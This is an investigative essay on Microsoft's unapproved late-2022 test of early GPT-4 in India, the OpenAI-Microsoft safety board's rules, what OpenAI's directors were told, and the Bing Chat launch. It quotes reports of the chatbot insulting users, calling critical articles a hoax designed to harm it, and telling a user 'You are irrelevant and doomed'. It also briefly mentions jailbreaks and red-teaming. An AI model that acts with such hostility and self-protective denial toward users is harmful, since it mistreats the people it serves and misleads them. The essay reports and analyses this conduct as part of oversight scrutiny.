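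Gupta's chatbot sounded very much like the public Bing Chat, which did run on GPT-4. Digital Trends noted the same sentence forms and the same smiling emoji. Some of the wording is also very similar. In December, Gupta's chatbot called Musk's tweet a hoax that someone had designed to mislead people. *AI-powered Bing Chat loses its mind when fed Ars Technica article* (Edwards, 2023) reports that when a Reddit user confronted Bing Chat in February with an article about its weaknesses, its reply included the phrase "a hoax that has been created by someone who wants to harm me".

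The most detailed outside argument about what lay behind this style came from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning. In February 2023 he argued that Bing Chat was a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had fine-tuned in a hurry on sample conversations, with little or no RLHF. He had no inside knowledge and was inferring this from the chatbot's behaviour and Microsoft's public remarks. His reasoning went roughly like this:

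1. Microsoft called the model more powerful than ChatGPT but would not say whether it was GPT-4, which would be odd if it were only an improved GPT-3.
2. Fine-tuning a model to imitate sample conversations is quick and fairly simple. RLHF is slow and difficult, and Microsoft was racing to launch before Google.
3. A model that has only learned to imitate will continue whatever kind of conversation it finds itself in. If a user starts a fight, the likeliest continuation is more fighting.
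4. RLHF discourages this, because human raters give hostile replies low marks. ChatGPT therefore tended to return to politeness after a bad turn.
5. Bing Chat did not return to politeness. It got steadily worse, and it repeated phrases in the way that models without RLHF often do.

Microsoft's confirmation in March 2023 proved Gwern right about GPT-4. His claim about RLHF remains unresolved. Charles Duhigg, who reported from inside Microsoft for the New Yorker later that year, described the company using RLHF on its copy of GPT-4, but Gwern suspected that this happened after the launch. Gwern was also less certain about GPT-4 than he now appears, since before the confirmation he passed on an anonymous source's claim that the model was not GPT-4.

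Gupta's exchange fits the third and fifth steps well. Gupta insulted the chatbot and it insulted Gupta. The list of contrasts that another user posted in the thread is a good example of the repetition. Parakhin gave a partly similar explanation of the public chatbot's behaviour. He wrote that in long conversations the model lost track of who had said what and continued the argument.

But those steps are about how Microsoft trained the chatbot, and they would apply to any capable model that had learned by imitation alone, so an older Sydney could have behaved in the same way. Gwern also took the Indian posts of November 2022 to be the earliest reports of Sydney, so his timeline did not include an older chatbot of the same name. We therefore can't use his argument to determine which of the two Gupta had met.

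The close similarities in wording, more than the general hostility, suggest that Microsoft had trained or instructed the two chatbots in much the same way. If it had fine-tuned an older model and then GPT-4 on the same sample conversations, both might have picked up the same habits. A simpler explanation is that Gupta's chatbot was an earlier stage of Bing Chat and used the same model.

GPT-4 would also have been wrong about who ran Twitter, so that mistake doesn't show that users in India had an older model. Most of GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, more than a year before Musk bought the company. Bing Chat made similar errors in February 2023 even though it could search the web. In a Reddit conversation that Willison collected, it got a film's release date wrong and then insisted that the year was still 2022.

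The chatbot mentioned Parag Agrawal, who became Twitter's chief executive at the end of November 2021, after most of GPT-4's training data had ended. Microsoft and Nvidia had announced their model in October 2021, so it could not have learned of his appointment from its original training either. Unless the user supplied the name, the chatbot probably got it from a web page that Bing had found, or from a small amount of newer training data. This slightly favours GPT-4, because web search was central to Microsoft's Prometheus layer, but Microsoft's Bing bots had been drawing answers from web pages since 2017.

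Microsoft's admission that it used early GPT-4 in India in 2022 matters more than any of these clues, because it removes an objection that was reasonable before August 2024, that Microsoft had no GPT-4 chatbot in India for Gupta to use. However, the admission as Senator Warren and Representative Trahan described it gives no month and does not connect the test with Gupta or anyone else on the forum.

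The evidence makes GPT-4 the more likely explanation. I can't be more confident than that, because the answer depends on how many people were in the test, and Microsoft has not published that number.

### A worked example

Suppose that Microsoft was running both models in India at the same time, as in an ordinary limited live test. Let *f* be the share of chat sessions that used GPT-4, and let *r* be the number of times more likely a GPT-4 session was to produce a complaint. The chance that a given complaint came from a GPT-4 session is then

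*fr* / (*fr* + 1 − *f*).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5,000 of 100,000 chat sessions used GPT-4 and 95,000 used the older model, so that *f* is 5 per cent. Suppose also that one in 5,000 GPT-4 sessions led to a complaint on the forum, compared with one in 100,000 sessions with the older model, so that *r* is 20. On average, the GPT-4 sessions would have produced 1 complaint and the older model's sessions 0.95. A complaint found on the forum would then have a 1 in 1.95 chance, or about 51 per cent, of being about GPT-4.

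That is close to a coin toss, even though GPT-4 was twenty times as likely to cause a complaint. The older model had nineteen times as many sessions, and this almost cancels the difference. Other invented values give very different answers:

| Share of sessions using GPT-4 (*f*) | *r* = 5 | *r* = 20 | *r* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 50% |
| 5% | 21% | 51% | 84% |
| 25% | 63% | 87% | 97% |

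The arguments about Sydney's style and change of character are about the size of *r*. If the older Sydney was bland and almost never abused anyone, *r* for a complaint like Gupta's could be in the hundreds, and Gupta would probably have been using GPT-4 even if the test was very small. If both versions had learned from the same sample conversations, *r* could be close to 1, and Gupta would most likely have been using whichever model had more sessions.

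No public evidence gives a value for *f*. It could have been a fraction of one per cent, or it could have been 100 per cent for a few weeks if Microsoft had moved the whole Indian chat feature to GPT-4, in which case every complaint from those weeks would have been about GPT-4. The user whose access began in mid-December and stopped in early January seems to have been in a temporary experiment, but the older Sydney was also an experiment, so this doesn't show which model they were using.

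More posts in the same thread would not help much, because each complaint has the same chance of being about GPT-4 if *f* and *r* stay the same. The posts are also not independent, since people probably found the thread by searching for the chatbot's name after it had been rude to them. A sudden rise in complaints after the test's known start date would be much better evidence, but that would require counts from before and after that date.

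Microsoft could settle the question from its records of which users had which version, if it still has them. When Fortune asked about Gupta's exchange in February 2023, the company did not comment and referred Mollman to Ribas's blog post about the new Bing.

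## Did the test need the joint safety board's approval?

Whichever model Gupta was using, Microsoft conceded that it had run early GPT-4 in India before any safety approval. This broke Microsoft's arrangement with OpenAI only if the arrangement required approval for a test. The rules of the Deployment Safety Board (DSB) are secret. Outsiders know them mainly from a few sentences the two companies wrote in October 2023, about a year after the test.

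### What the companies have disclosed

Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the British government asked AI companies to describe their safety policies. Microsoft (2023) replied that it had set capability thresholds with OpenAI for their models. A model that crosses a threshold goes to the DSB for review before its "first release or downstream deployment". Downstream deployment generally means putting an existing model into a product, as Microsoft did when it built GPT-4 into Bing.

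The review includes "model capability discovery", or finding out what a model can do. Developers don't choose all the skills a large language model learns from its training text, so they have to test for them afterwards. Microsoft said the companies had set up the DSB's processes in 2021, before any law or outside commitment required them, and had used them for several models, including GPT-4.

OpenAI (2023) answered the same request and described the DSB in stronger terms, saying that it "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". This wording covers Microsoft's deployments as well as OpenAI's, and it suggests that a company needs the board's approval before it can deploy. Microsoft had mentioned only a review, which could end in advice that a company is free to ignore.

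OpenAI added that GPT-4 was "the first eligible deployment", so the India test can't be excused on the grounds that GPT-4 was below the threshold. The early version that Microsoft used there should have been above it too, because later fine-tuning mostly changes a model's style.

Microsoft also runs its own review after the DSB's. It tests the model inside the finished product, where filters and instructions may have changed the model's behavior. OpenAI has no part in this second review as Microsoft described it, so passing it would not replace the DSB's approval.

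The India test may have gone through an internal check at Microsoft. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024), the company has had a Sensitive Uses program since 2017, and employees must report any use of AI that could foreseeably cause serious harm, including psychological injury. Employees reported more than 900 cases between 2019 and May 2024, when the report was published, including 300 in 2023. Microsoft does not seem to have said whether the India test was among them.

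### A review from start to finish

The companies have documented parts of the DSB's procedure and left out others.

| Step | Documented | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model above a capability threshold, before its first release or downstream deployment | The threshold itself, and what counts as a release or a deployment |
| Notice | Nothing | Who has to tell the DSB about a planned deployment, and how far ahead |
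| Evidence | Teams from the companies prepare records of the risks they have found, measured and managed, using adversarial testing and outside evaluators where appropriate | How much evidence the DSB needs, and what the records on GPT-4 contained |
| Decision | The DSB approves decisions by either company to deploy | The members, the voting rule, and whether either company has a veto |
| Enforcement | Nothing | What happens if a company deploys without approval, and whether the DSB can halt a product already in use |

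People sometimes cite a 2023 Verge interview with Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, as a source on the joint safety board (DSB). *OpenAI-Microsoft partnership*, a post on an AI safety forum, lists the interview with the two companies' statements but still calls the details "opaque". In August 2024, Senator Warren and Representative Trahan were still asking OpenAI for the threshold and the decision process.

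The board's power over the India test would have depended on its voting rule. Suppose that each company has half the seats and that its members vote together. If a deployment needs a majority in favour, either company can block the other. If a deployment goes ahead unless a majority objects, neither can stop the other.

The lack of a rule on notice also matters, because a review begins only if someone asks for it, and the teams that prepare the evidence are the ones that want to deploy the model. Kokotajlo said the DSB learned of the India test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely. If he was right, the DSB had no reliable way of finding out about deployments.

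A refusal from the DSB would have been difficult to enforce in any case. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models outside OpenAI and Microsoft. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. If Microsoft already had GPT-4's weights in 2022, OpenAI may have had no technical way to stop the test, and a refusal would have worked only if Microsoft chose to respect it.

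### How a search engine tests a new version on its users

Search companies constantly try out changes on real users, usually to something minor such as the layout of a page or the order of the results. Microsoft has not published the settings of the India test, but a limited live test generally works like this:

1. Engineers build the new version and run it alongside the current one.
2. They choose who may see it, such as people in one country who search in English, and what share of them, such as 1 per cent.
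3. Software assigns each of those people to the new version or the old one, more or less at random. It usually remembers the choice, so that the same person gets the same version the next day.
4. The engineers compare the two groups. They look at how often people click on a result, how soon they search again, whether they return, and how many complain.
5. If the new version does better, the engineers raise its share of the traffic in stages. If it does worse, they set the share to zero and everyone goes back to the old version.

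Random assignment makes the comparison fair. Both groups use Bing in the same weeks and read the same news, so any large difference between them probably comes from the new version.

A company can start such a test just by changing a setting, without announcing it or renaming the product. The engineers still see the old version as the product and the new one as a candidate, so they have no obvious reason to think of the test as a release. But the people in the test are ordinary users who may not know they are in it.

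A small share of users can also be a lot of people. If, to use invented numbers, a million people in a country use Bing in a week and 1 per cent of them get the new version, the test reaches 10,000 people. Though nobody called it a release, such a test would have given GPT-4 to roughly 200 times as many outsiders as OpenAI's expert testing, which involved 50 or so people.

The switch to GPT-4 would have been especially easy to overlook in India, because the engineers who replaced the model behind the older Sydney could have seen it as one more update to a long-running experiment. For the DSB, it would have been the first time the public used the most powerful model OpenAI had built.

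Microsoft's executives openly favored testing products on the public. In an Axios interview in early 2023, Mehdi argued that a company has to put a product in front of real users to test it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*. He had a point, since a laboratory can't reproduce everything users will type.

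A live test is nevertheless poor at detecting rare and serious failures, because engineers mostly compare averages. Suppose users have 10,000 conversations with the new chatbot and normally rate 8,000 of them as useful. If the chatbot turns abusive in two conversations that users would otherwise have rated useful, the number falls to 7,998. Chance alone typically moves it by about 40 in either direction, so engineers won't notice the abuse unless someone reads the complaints. In India, Parakhin's team seems to have missed at least some of the complaints.

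### If any exposure to the public counts

On the strictest reading of the rules, Microsoft needed approval as soon as anyone outside the two companies could use the model. Most of the published wording supports this. Microsoft referred to a model's first release "or" downstream deployment, so a deployment could trigger a review even if nobody called it a release. The threshold is also based on what the model can do, and neither company mentioned a minimum number of users.

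The purpose of the review also suggests that the test needed approval. If reviewers are supposed to discover a model's capabilities before people use it, they need to do so before the first test on users, because those capabilities may otherwise only be discovered during the test.

Microsoft has also used the word "release" for limited exposure. Its 2024 report recommended a "controlled release to a limited number of users", followed by wider releases, and required teams to assess and manage risks before deployment. Microsoft described Bing Chat's public preview of February 2023 as a "limited release preview" and said the product had gone through numerous rounds of testing beforehand. In both cases, safety work came before even a limited release.

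These examples suggest what the rule was in 2022, but they don't prove it. Microsoft drew up its formal requirements for generative AI in 2023, after the India test. The preview also differed from the India test because Microsoft had announced it and people had joined a waiting list to take part.

Roose described the DSB's remit more narrowly. In his article, as the NZ Herald reprinted it, the DSB was supposed to review new models before they were "publicly released". A quiet test on a small share of Indian users might not count as a public release. But this was a journalist's summary, and OpenAI itself used the word "deploy".

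### If a small experiment falls below the trigger

Microsoft could have argued that the DSB's approval was for launches, and that a limited live test was part of preparing for one. There is a sensible case for such a rule, because reviewers make better decisions when they know how a product behaves with real users, and they wouldn't learn this if all exposure before approval were forbidden. A test that engineers can end in minutes is a fairly cautious way to gather that evidence.

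Getting the DSB's approval would have meant a long wait, because OpenAI did not finish its safety work on GPT-4 until shortly before the release in March 2023. Microsoft could hardly have given the DSB complete evidence in November 2022, because much of it did not exist yet. A product team in a hurry would have had a strong reason to decide that its test did not need approval.

Whether a small test is safe depends on the kind of harm. If a chatbot insults one user in every few thousand, a test with a hundredth of the users produces about a hundredth of the insults. But if it gives out dangerous information, a single user with bad intentions may be enough to cause serious harm.

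OpenAI tested for that second kind of harm before it released GPT-4. Its testers compared the model with ordinary search engines on questions related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 alone was not enough to let someone build such a weapon. Other experts tested how useful the model was for hacking and writing deceptive messages, and OpenAI then trained it to refuse malicious requests of this kind.

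The results were fairly reassuring, but OpenAI was still doing this work when Microsoft ran the India test, so the version in Bing may have lacked some of the refusals that OpenAI added because of it. Microsoft may have had its own filters, and a search chatbot with a narrow purpose may have been harder to misuse, but a review was meant to check such things.

The published wording is the bigger problem for this reading. The threshold is based on capability, and GPT-4 is equally capable however many people use it, so a test's small size can't put it below the threshold. The test would be exempt only if it didn't count as "deployment", and neither company has published a definition of that word that excludes experiments.

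Shaw said in June 2024 that Microsoft had first "released" technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023. Microsoft later conceded that the India test used GPT-4, so his statement could be true only if the test was not a release. The company may well have made that distinction internally, but Shaw did not use it as a defence, since he denied that the tests had involved OpenAI's models at all.

### If the DSB did not yet exist in its later form

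Shaw also said that a "predecessor" to the DSB had reviewed and approved the early 2023 release. The DSB may therefore not have existed yet, in which case Microsoft could not have broken the board's rules in 2022.

The companies' own statements make this hard to accept. OpenAI wrote in October 2023 about lessons from "the DSB's review of GPT-4" and did not mention an earlier body. Microsoft dated the DSB's processes to 2021. Shaw may have been mistaken, as he was about the model in the same reply.

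He may also have been more precise than the others. Microsoft dated the DSB's *processes* to 2021, not the board itself. Staff from the two companies could have followed those processes in a group with a different name or different members, which then became the DSB during 2023. By October the companies might have been using the new name for the group's earlier work too.

Even then, the change of name would not help Microsoft's case much. Shaw relied on the predecessor's approval of the early 2023 release, so that group must have been able to give approval, and Microsoft could have asked it a few months earlier. Whoever told Kokotajlo that the approval was missing also seems to have believed that Microsoft had someone to ask for it.

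A better version of the argument is that the threshold for review may not have been set when the India test began. Microsoft gave a date for the review processes but not for the thresholds that trigger them. GPT-4 was the first model to qualify, so the companies may have settled on a threshold only while preparing to review it. If the test had already begun by then, Microsoft did not ignore a written threshold by starting it.

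Microsoft's remark that it had used the process for "several frontier models" might have helped to test this idea if Microsoft had said when. Some of those reviews may have come before GPT-4, which would mean the companies were already sending models to the DSB without waiting for one to cross the threshold. Or they may all have come later. By October 2023 OpenAI had also released the image generator DALL-E 3 and a version of GPT-4 that could interpret pictures.

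### Which reading fits Microsoft's concession

Warren and Trahan (2024) wrote in their letter that Microsoft had admitted using early GPT-4 in India "prior to safety approval". Taken at face value, the phrase fits the strict reading best, since people don't normally say something happened before approval if it never needed any. But the phrase may be the lawmakers' own, and they cited no DSB rule. To show what review was normal in 2022, they pointed in a footnote to an OpenAI article from that March, which listed risk analysis before deployment as part of the company's approach. That was OpenAI's own practice and did not necessarily bind Microsoft.

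Even without that phrase, the strict reading has the most support. OpenAI's description covers deployments by either company, GPT-4 was above the threshold, and people in India were using it in a Microsoft product. Microsoft probably needed approval from the DSB, which may have had a different name at the time.

The main reason for doubt is that both companies described the rules as they stood in October 2023. Microsoft wrote that it was still refining the process, and OpenAI said it had learned "valuable lessons" from the review of GPT-4. The rules of late 2022 may have been looser or less clear about experiments, and the India test may have been one reason for tightening them.

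## What were OpenAI's directors told?

OpenAI's directors reportedly learned of the India test by chance in the winter of 2022, from an employee, after a long meeting at which Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it. If Microsoft needed approval for the test, its failure to get it was a matter for the directors, who could dismiss Altman, as well as for the joint safety board (DSB).

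The main sources for this story are two investigations. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, covered it in her biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, which the Journal excerpted in March 2025. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz also covered it in the New Yorker in April 2026. Several people involved testified under oath in 2025 and 2026, in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, an early funder of OpenAI, brought against Altman and the company.

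### The three features

"Winter 2022" must mean the end of that year, because OpenAI did not finish training GPT-4 until August. The directors were considering features OpenAI planned to add to the model, three of which were contested. Altman reportedly told them the DSB had approved all three. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, asked for the paperwork and found an approval for only one.

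TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025), a summary of Hagey's excerpt, says bluntly that Altman "misrepresented safety approvals". The claim that he was wrong seems fairly well supported, since he made a specific statement and Toner compared it with documents. It is harder to tell whether he knew he was wrong. He might have relied on a colleague who told him the approvals were settled, or considered a review in progress as good as finished.

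A missing document also doesn't necessarily mean that the DSB never gave its approval. Toner testified that the DSB's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for the Verge. If the methods were slapdash in 2022, members might have agreed to a feature in conversation and never written it down. But then one of them could have told Toner so, which would probably have settled the question.

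OpenAI was still planning the features when the directors discussed them, so it had time to get the missing approvals before anyone used them, but Microsoft had already let members of the public in India use the model.

### What McCauley heard on her way out

Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had been a director since November 2018. As she left the meeting, an employee reportedly told her that Microsoft had tested the model in India without the DSB's approval.

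The complaints are that Altman told the board something false about the features and didn't tell it about the India test. The omission is harder to judge because that requires knowing what he knew and what the directors could reasonably expect to hear from him. Chief executives leave most of what happens at a company out of board meetings.

However, the two matters seem to belong to the same meeting, which makes the silence harder to excuse. If Altman had just been telling the directors what the DSB had approved, he would have known the subject interested them, and a Microsoft test that it had not approved was an obvious thing to bring up.

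Directors who knew that Microsoft had skipped a joint review could also have asked that winter for firmer terms on who could use a new model and when. OpenAI and Microsoft announced a renewed partnership in January 2023, and Microsoft invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year.

In testimony that the jury saw on 7 May 2026, McCauley said she had believed the nonprofit was "structured to resist pressure from investors", according to Piedmont Exedra, but the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the directors informed. Microsoft was OpenAI's most important investor, so the India test was close to the situation the structure was meant to handle.

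Still, at least one director knew about the test after that conversation. It is unclear what McCauley and her colleagues did next. They had the authority both to demand a written explanation from Altman and to ask the DSB's members to appear before them. Altman's silence explains why the directors learned of the test late and from someone other than him, but not why they took no visible action once they knew.

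### Where the accounts differ

The published accounts disagree on three points, and none of the disagreements is fatal to the story.

The accounts differ first on who found out. In TBPN Digest's summary of Hagey's reporting, "board members" discovered that Altman had not disclosed the test. The story about the employee mentions only McCauley. She presumably told the others, which would make both accounts correct but would mean that most of the directors heard the news third-hand.

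The accounts also differ on whether Microsoft had tested GPT-4 or "an early version of ChatGPT". The second phrase is probably loose wording, since Microsoft has conceded that the model was GPT-4, and by 2026 many people used "ChatGPT" to mean any OpenAI chatbot.

The disagreement over whether OpenAI advised Microsoft against the test matters more. If it did, as Madhyamam Online reported, citing the New Yorker, the people who gave that advice should have told the directors. If it didn't, OpenAI may have learned of the test only once it was running, and might have had very little time to tell anyone before the meeting.

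Hagey's book and the New Yorker article are not fully independent. Only a few people attended the meeting, and any reporter reconstructing it would have gone to the same former directors. Their agreement about what Altman left out may therefore rely on one person's memory. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, was apparently not that source for Hagey, since he testified that he had not spoken to her for the Journal article.

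Jacob Hilton told the New Yorker that the episode was "kind of completely ignored". His remark would count against Altman only if he meant that OpenAI's leaders ignored the breach afterwards. Hilton was not a director, so he can support the claim that a breach took place but not the claim about what Altman told the meeting.

### What Toner said in May 2024

In a podcast interview in late May 2024, about a week before the New York Times reported Kokotajlo's claim about the India test, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly given the directors inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had. As a result, she said, they could not tell how well those processes were working.

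She did not name India. Her complaint fits the three features much better, since "inaccurate information" describes a false statement about approvals rather than a failure to mention a test. She may also have had India in mind, or left it out because it involved a partner's confidential business, but the interview can't count as an earlier confirmation of the India story.

It does show that she had described the general problem before Kokotajlo spoke, when few people outside the two companies had heard of the DSB, so she did not make up her complaint about safety approvals afterward.

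### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

A similar argument broke out the following year over GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. The DSB had already reviewed GPT-4, and the question was whether the revised version needed its own review. As in India, where Microsoft could have argued that a small experiment did not count as a deployment, someone who wanted to move quickly had a reason to read the rules narrowly.

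Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, gave the most direct evidence. She said under oath that Altman had falsely told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the DSB (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). She was one of the few witnesses on the subject who could speak from their own knowledge about what Altman had said.

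Press accounts of Murati's testimony differed slightly. Peters wrote that Altman lied to her, while Futurism wrote that he had "incorrectly" told her the lawyers had cleared the model. The difference matters because an executive who misunderstands a lawyer can say something incorrect without lying. Murati saw it as part of a habit. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* quoted her concern about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

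Sutskever included the episode in a 52-page memo to the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. One section was titled "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Jason was Jason Kwon, whom the memo identified as OpenAI's general counsel. In 2024, Kwon described the DSB's role to a group of senators.

OpenAI's lawyer questioned Sutskever closely about that section on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* shows how little of it he knew at first hand:

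- All the screenshots in the section came from Murati.
- He never spoke to Kwon about the matter.
- He did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had in fact gone through the DSB.
- He had thought he knew whether Altman supported or opposed a review, but realised later that he had only heard it from someone else.

He had since learned nothing that contradicted Murati, but he said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

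Murati's sworn testimony is good evidence that Altman gave her a false account of the lawyers' view on GPT-4 Turbo. The evidence that OpenAI released the model without a review is weaker, because Murati could have discovered the mistake and sent the model to the DSB anyway.

Musk's side hired David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as an expert on nonprofits. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him to assume that both claims were true, meaning that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others it needed none. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He also said that directors could not accept a chief executive who failed to give them complete and reliable information.

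Schizer was answering questions about assumed facts, so his answers don't prove those facts. His reasoning is still useful for judging the India test. In his view, whether a breach should be reported doesn't depend on its outcome, because directors who hear only about the breaches that go badly can't know whether a safety process works. The India test may have hurt nobody beyond a few insulted users, but by Schizer's reasoning that wouldn't mean Altman had nothing to report.

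### India under oath

Sworn testimony should count for more than an account given to a journalist, because witnesses can be cross-examined and risk prosecution if they lie. The best-known testimony about the Deployment Safety Board concerned GPT-4 Turbo, but at least one report of the trial links McCauley's evidence to India.

According to a trial report on the website Sarkari Forms, McCauley testified that Altman had been dishonest about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo. In this account, Altman had wrongly said that the legal department thought the model did not need a review by the safety board "before its launch in India".

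This very probably mixes two events. The part about the lawyers matches what Murati said about GPT-4 Turbo in 2023, but the part about India matches the test of late 2022, before GPT-4 Turbo existed. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo, it offered the model to developers generally, not to India first.

The reporter may have combined two examples that McCauley gave one after the other, an easy mistake when listening to a video in a courtroom. Or McCauley may have confused them herself, at least two and a half years after the events. Piedmont Exedra wrote that she appeared nervous and that her testimony was halting at times.

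The full video or its transcript would show whether the reporter or McCauley made the mistake. If the reporter did, McCauley raised India under oath, and her testimony would be the best available evidence that a director knew of the test and held it against Altman. If McCauley did, her account of the earlier meeting would also be slightly weaker, because it too depends on her memory of who said what about which model.

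OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the jury found for OpenAI in May 2026 because Musk had sued too late. The jury therefore did not need to decide whether Altman had misled his directors about anything. Microsoft was also a defendant, and Lopatto noted that its lawyers kept asking witnesses to confirm that "Microsoft wasn't there". That was a fair question about most of the quarrels inside OpenAI, but it would have been strange to ask it about the India test, because Microsoft ran that test.

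### The case for Altman

Most accounts of the meeting come from people who later dismissed Altman or sympathised with those who did. He may have a good explanation for his silence, and two seem plausible.

Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, may not have known about the test. Microsoft ran it on its own search engine, and Kokotajlo was told that even the Deployment Safety Board found out only from reports of Bing's strange behaviour. Engineers who worked with Microsoft could have heard about the test some time before Altman did. The employee who spoke to McCauley, a director, knew about it before she did.

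This explanation is much weaker if OpenAI advised Microsoft against the test. Advice to a company's main partner about an unreleased model would normally reach whoever runs the partnership, and Altman dealt with Microsoft's leaders himself. But it is uncertain whether OpenAI gave this advice, and if it did, the advice could have come from an engineer in a routine call.

Altman may instead have known about the test and thought it was minor. Microsoft had a right to use OpenAI's models, the number of users may have been small, and the engineers could have stopped the test at any time. Nobody yet knew that such a chatbot would be front-page news in February 2023.

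His conduct over ChatGPT makes this easier to believe. The court heard a complaint that he had not told the directors about ChatGPT, according to Field and Lopatto's (2026) live coverage for the Verge. If he did not think his own company's new chatbot was worth mentioning beforehand, he was unlikely to mention a partner's experiment in another country. On this view, he had a very narrow idea of what directors needed to hear and was not hiding the India test in particular.

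That is a reasonable defence against the charge of deceit, but he could still have kept the directors badly informed. The comparison with ChatGPT is also imperfect, because OpenAI controlled that release and used a weaker model.

The second explanation seems more likely, mainly because an employee outside the leadership already knew about the test and thought it serious enough to approach a director. This conclusion deserves little confidence, because hardly anything is public about what Altman knew on the day of the meeting.

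### Did the episode help to get Altman dismissed?

The directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, about a year after the India test, and said he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned within days, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

The test in India was at most a small part of the directors' reasons for dismissing Altman. In their summary of what the court heard, Field and Lopatto first listed Altman's lack of candour about his interest in an OpenAI investment fund. They also listed a quarrel over a paper by Toner, the complaints from Murati and Sutskever, and the failure to disclose ChatGPT, but not the test in India. In its March 2024 summary of a law firm's inquiry, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and said that concerns about product safety had not caused it.

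Sutskever's testimony is consistent with this. He told the directors that Altman lied, undermined his executives and set them against one another, and he thought Altman should go. He had been considering this for at least a year, since about the time of the India test. But his reasons were mostly about how Altman treated colleagues, and the DSB dispute in his memo was the one about GPT-4 Turbo. That dispute was only weeks old when the directors acted.

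Timing may explain some of this. Sutskever said he had not thought it feasible to dismiss Altman until several directors left and most of those who remained were no longer "obviously friendly" with him. In the winter of 2022, the directors troubled by the India test probably did not have the votes to do much about it.

The case for the episode's importance is also stronger than the lists of reasons suggest. Al-Sibai's *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI* reports that Hagey based her account on dozens of interviews with insiders. Hagey included the test among the things that turned the directors against Altman. Transformer's *Book Review*, which covered her book and another on OpenAI, described Altman as too shrewd to leave "a fully-smoking gun". If the directors were judging a pattern, no single incident had to be decisive. McCauley spoke of "buckets of concerns",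 and the India test belongs in the one about resistance to oversight.

The episode might have been one of the first incidents that led Toner and McCauley to check what Altman told them. After that winter, they could recall a false statement about approvals and an undisclosed breach whenever he reassured them about something else. This could have affected their decision a year later even if nobody listed it as a reason, though that is a fairly modest guess about their state of mind.

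The directors never checked their view of the episode with the people who knew most about it. Toner testified that they did not hear from Altman or Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, before the decision, or consult Microsoft. Sutskever thought the process was rushed because the directors were inexperienced. They kept Altman out of it mainly for secrecy, as Sutskever believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

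## Did the India test affect the launch of Bing Chat?

OpenAI's directors took no visible action over the India test, and Microsoft launched Bing Chat within a few months, on 7 February 2023. The Bing team probably used some of what it measured in India, since that is the purpose of a limited live test. But the executives behind the launch do not seem to have heard about the chatbot's hostile replies to users there, or to have changed their plans because of them.

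### How Microsoft prepared

In its account of how it tried to make the chatbot safe, Microsoft (2024) dated its first work on GPT-4 to the late summer of 2022. That work began with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. Microsoft and OpenAI worked together to try to get harmful answers from the model without any added safeguards. Microsoft's own experts later attacked the chatbot itself, while other testers looked for faults without trying to misuse it.

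Human testers can hold only so many conversations, so Microsoft also automated some of the work:

1. Specialists wrote templates for conversations that might lead to harmful content.
2. A program used the templates to play the part of a user and chat with Bing.
3. GPT-4 labelled the conversations as harmful or not, following guidelines that Microsoft refined until the model's labels largely agreed with those of human reviewers.
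4. Microsoft used the labels to calculate how well Bing avoided harmful content.

Microsoft described this system a year after the launch, so it is unclear how much of it existed beforehand. Some of it probably did, because Brad Smith wrote in a blog post quoted by Semafor that the company's teams had built "bespoke measurement pipelines" before the release.

This work was serious, but Microsoft seems to have aimed it mostly at problems other than hostility toward users. Its examples of risks were harmful content, answers that no source supported, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. Parakhin described similar priorities in tweets collected in a comment on *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He said his team had focused on "accuracy, RAI issues, security" (RAI is responsible AI) and that the trouble with Sydney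 was a "genuine surprise". A reply such as "You are irrelevant and doomed" contains no dangerous instructions or slurs, so it could easily have passed a test for harmful content.

### Did the complaints reach the people in charge?

Microsoft did not specify in February 2023 what it had learned from testing Sydney in India. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft has reportedly been testing its Bing AI chatbot "for years"* (2023) quotes a fuller statement, in which the company said only that it was working "to incorporate the learnings and feedback". The engineers might have learned how fast the chatbot answered and how often people came back to it, but nothing about how polite its answers were.

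The Decoder concluded that Microsoft had known about the chatbot's flaws, because it had apparently tested the chatbot in India and Indonesia in November. That doesn't follow if, as Parakhin said, his team had missed the complaints.

Parakhin had an obvious reason to plead ignorance, so Microsoft's actions are better evidence than his statement. Microsoft launched Bing Chat without a cap on the length of conversations and imposed one ten days later, after the bad publicity. A cap is easy to add, so executives who were worried about the Indian complaints would have had little reason to leave it out. But they may also have known about the complaints and thought them too rare to matter, and Microsoft's actions don't rule that out.

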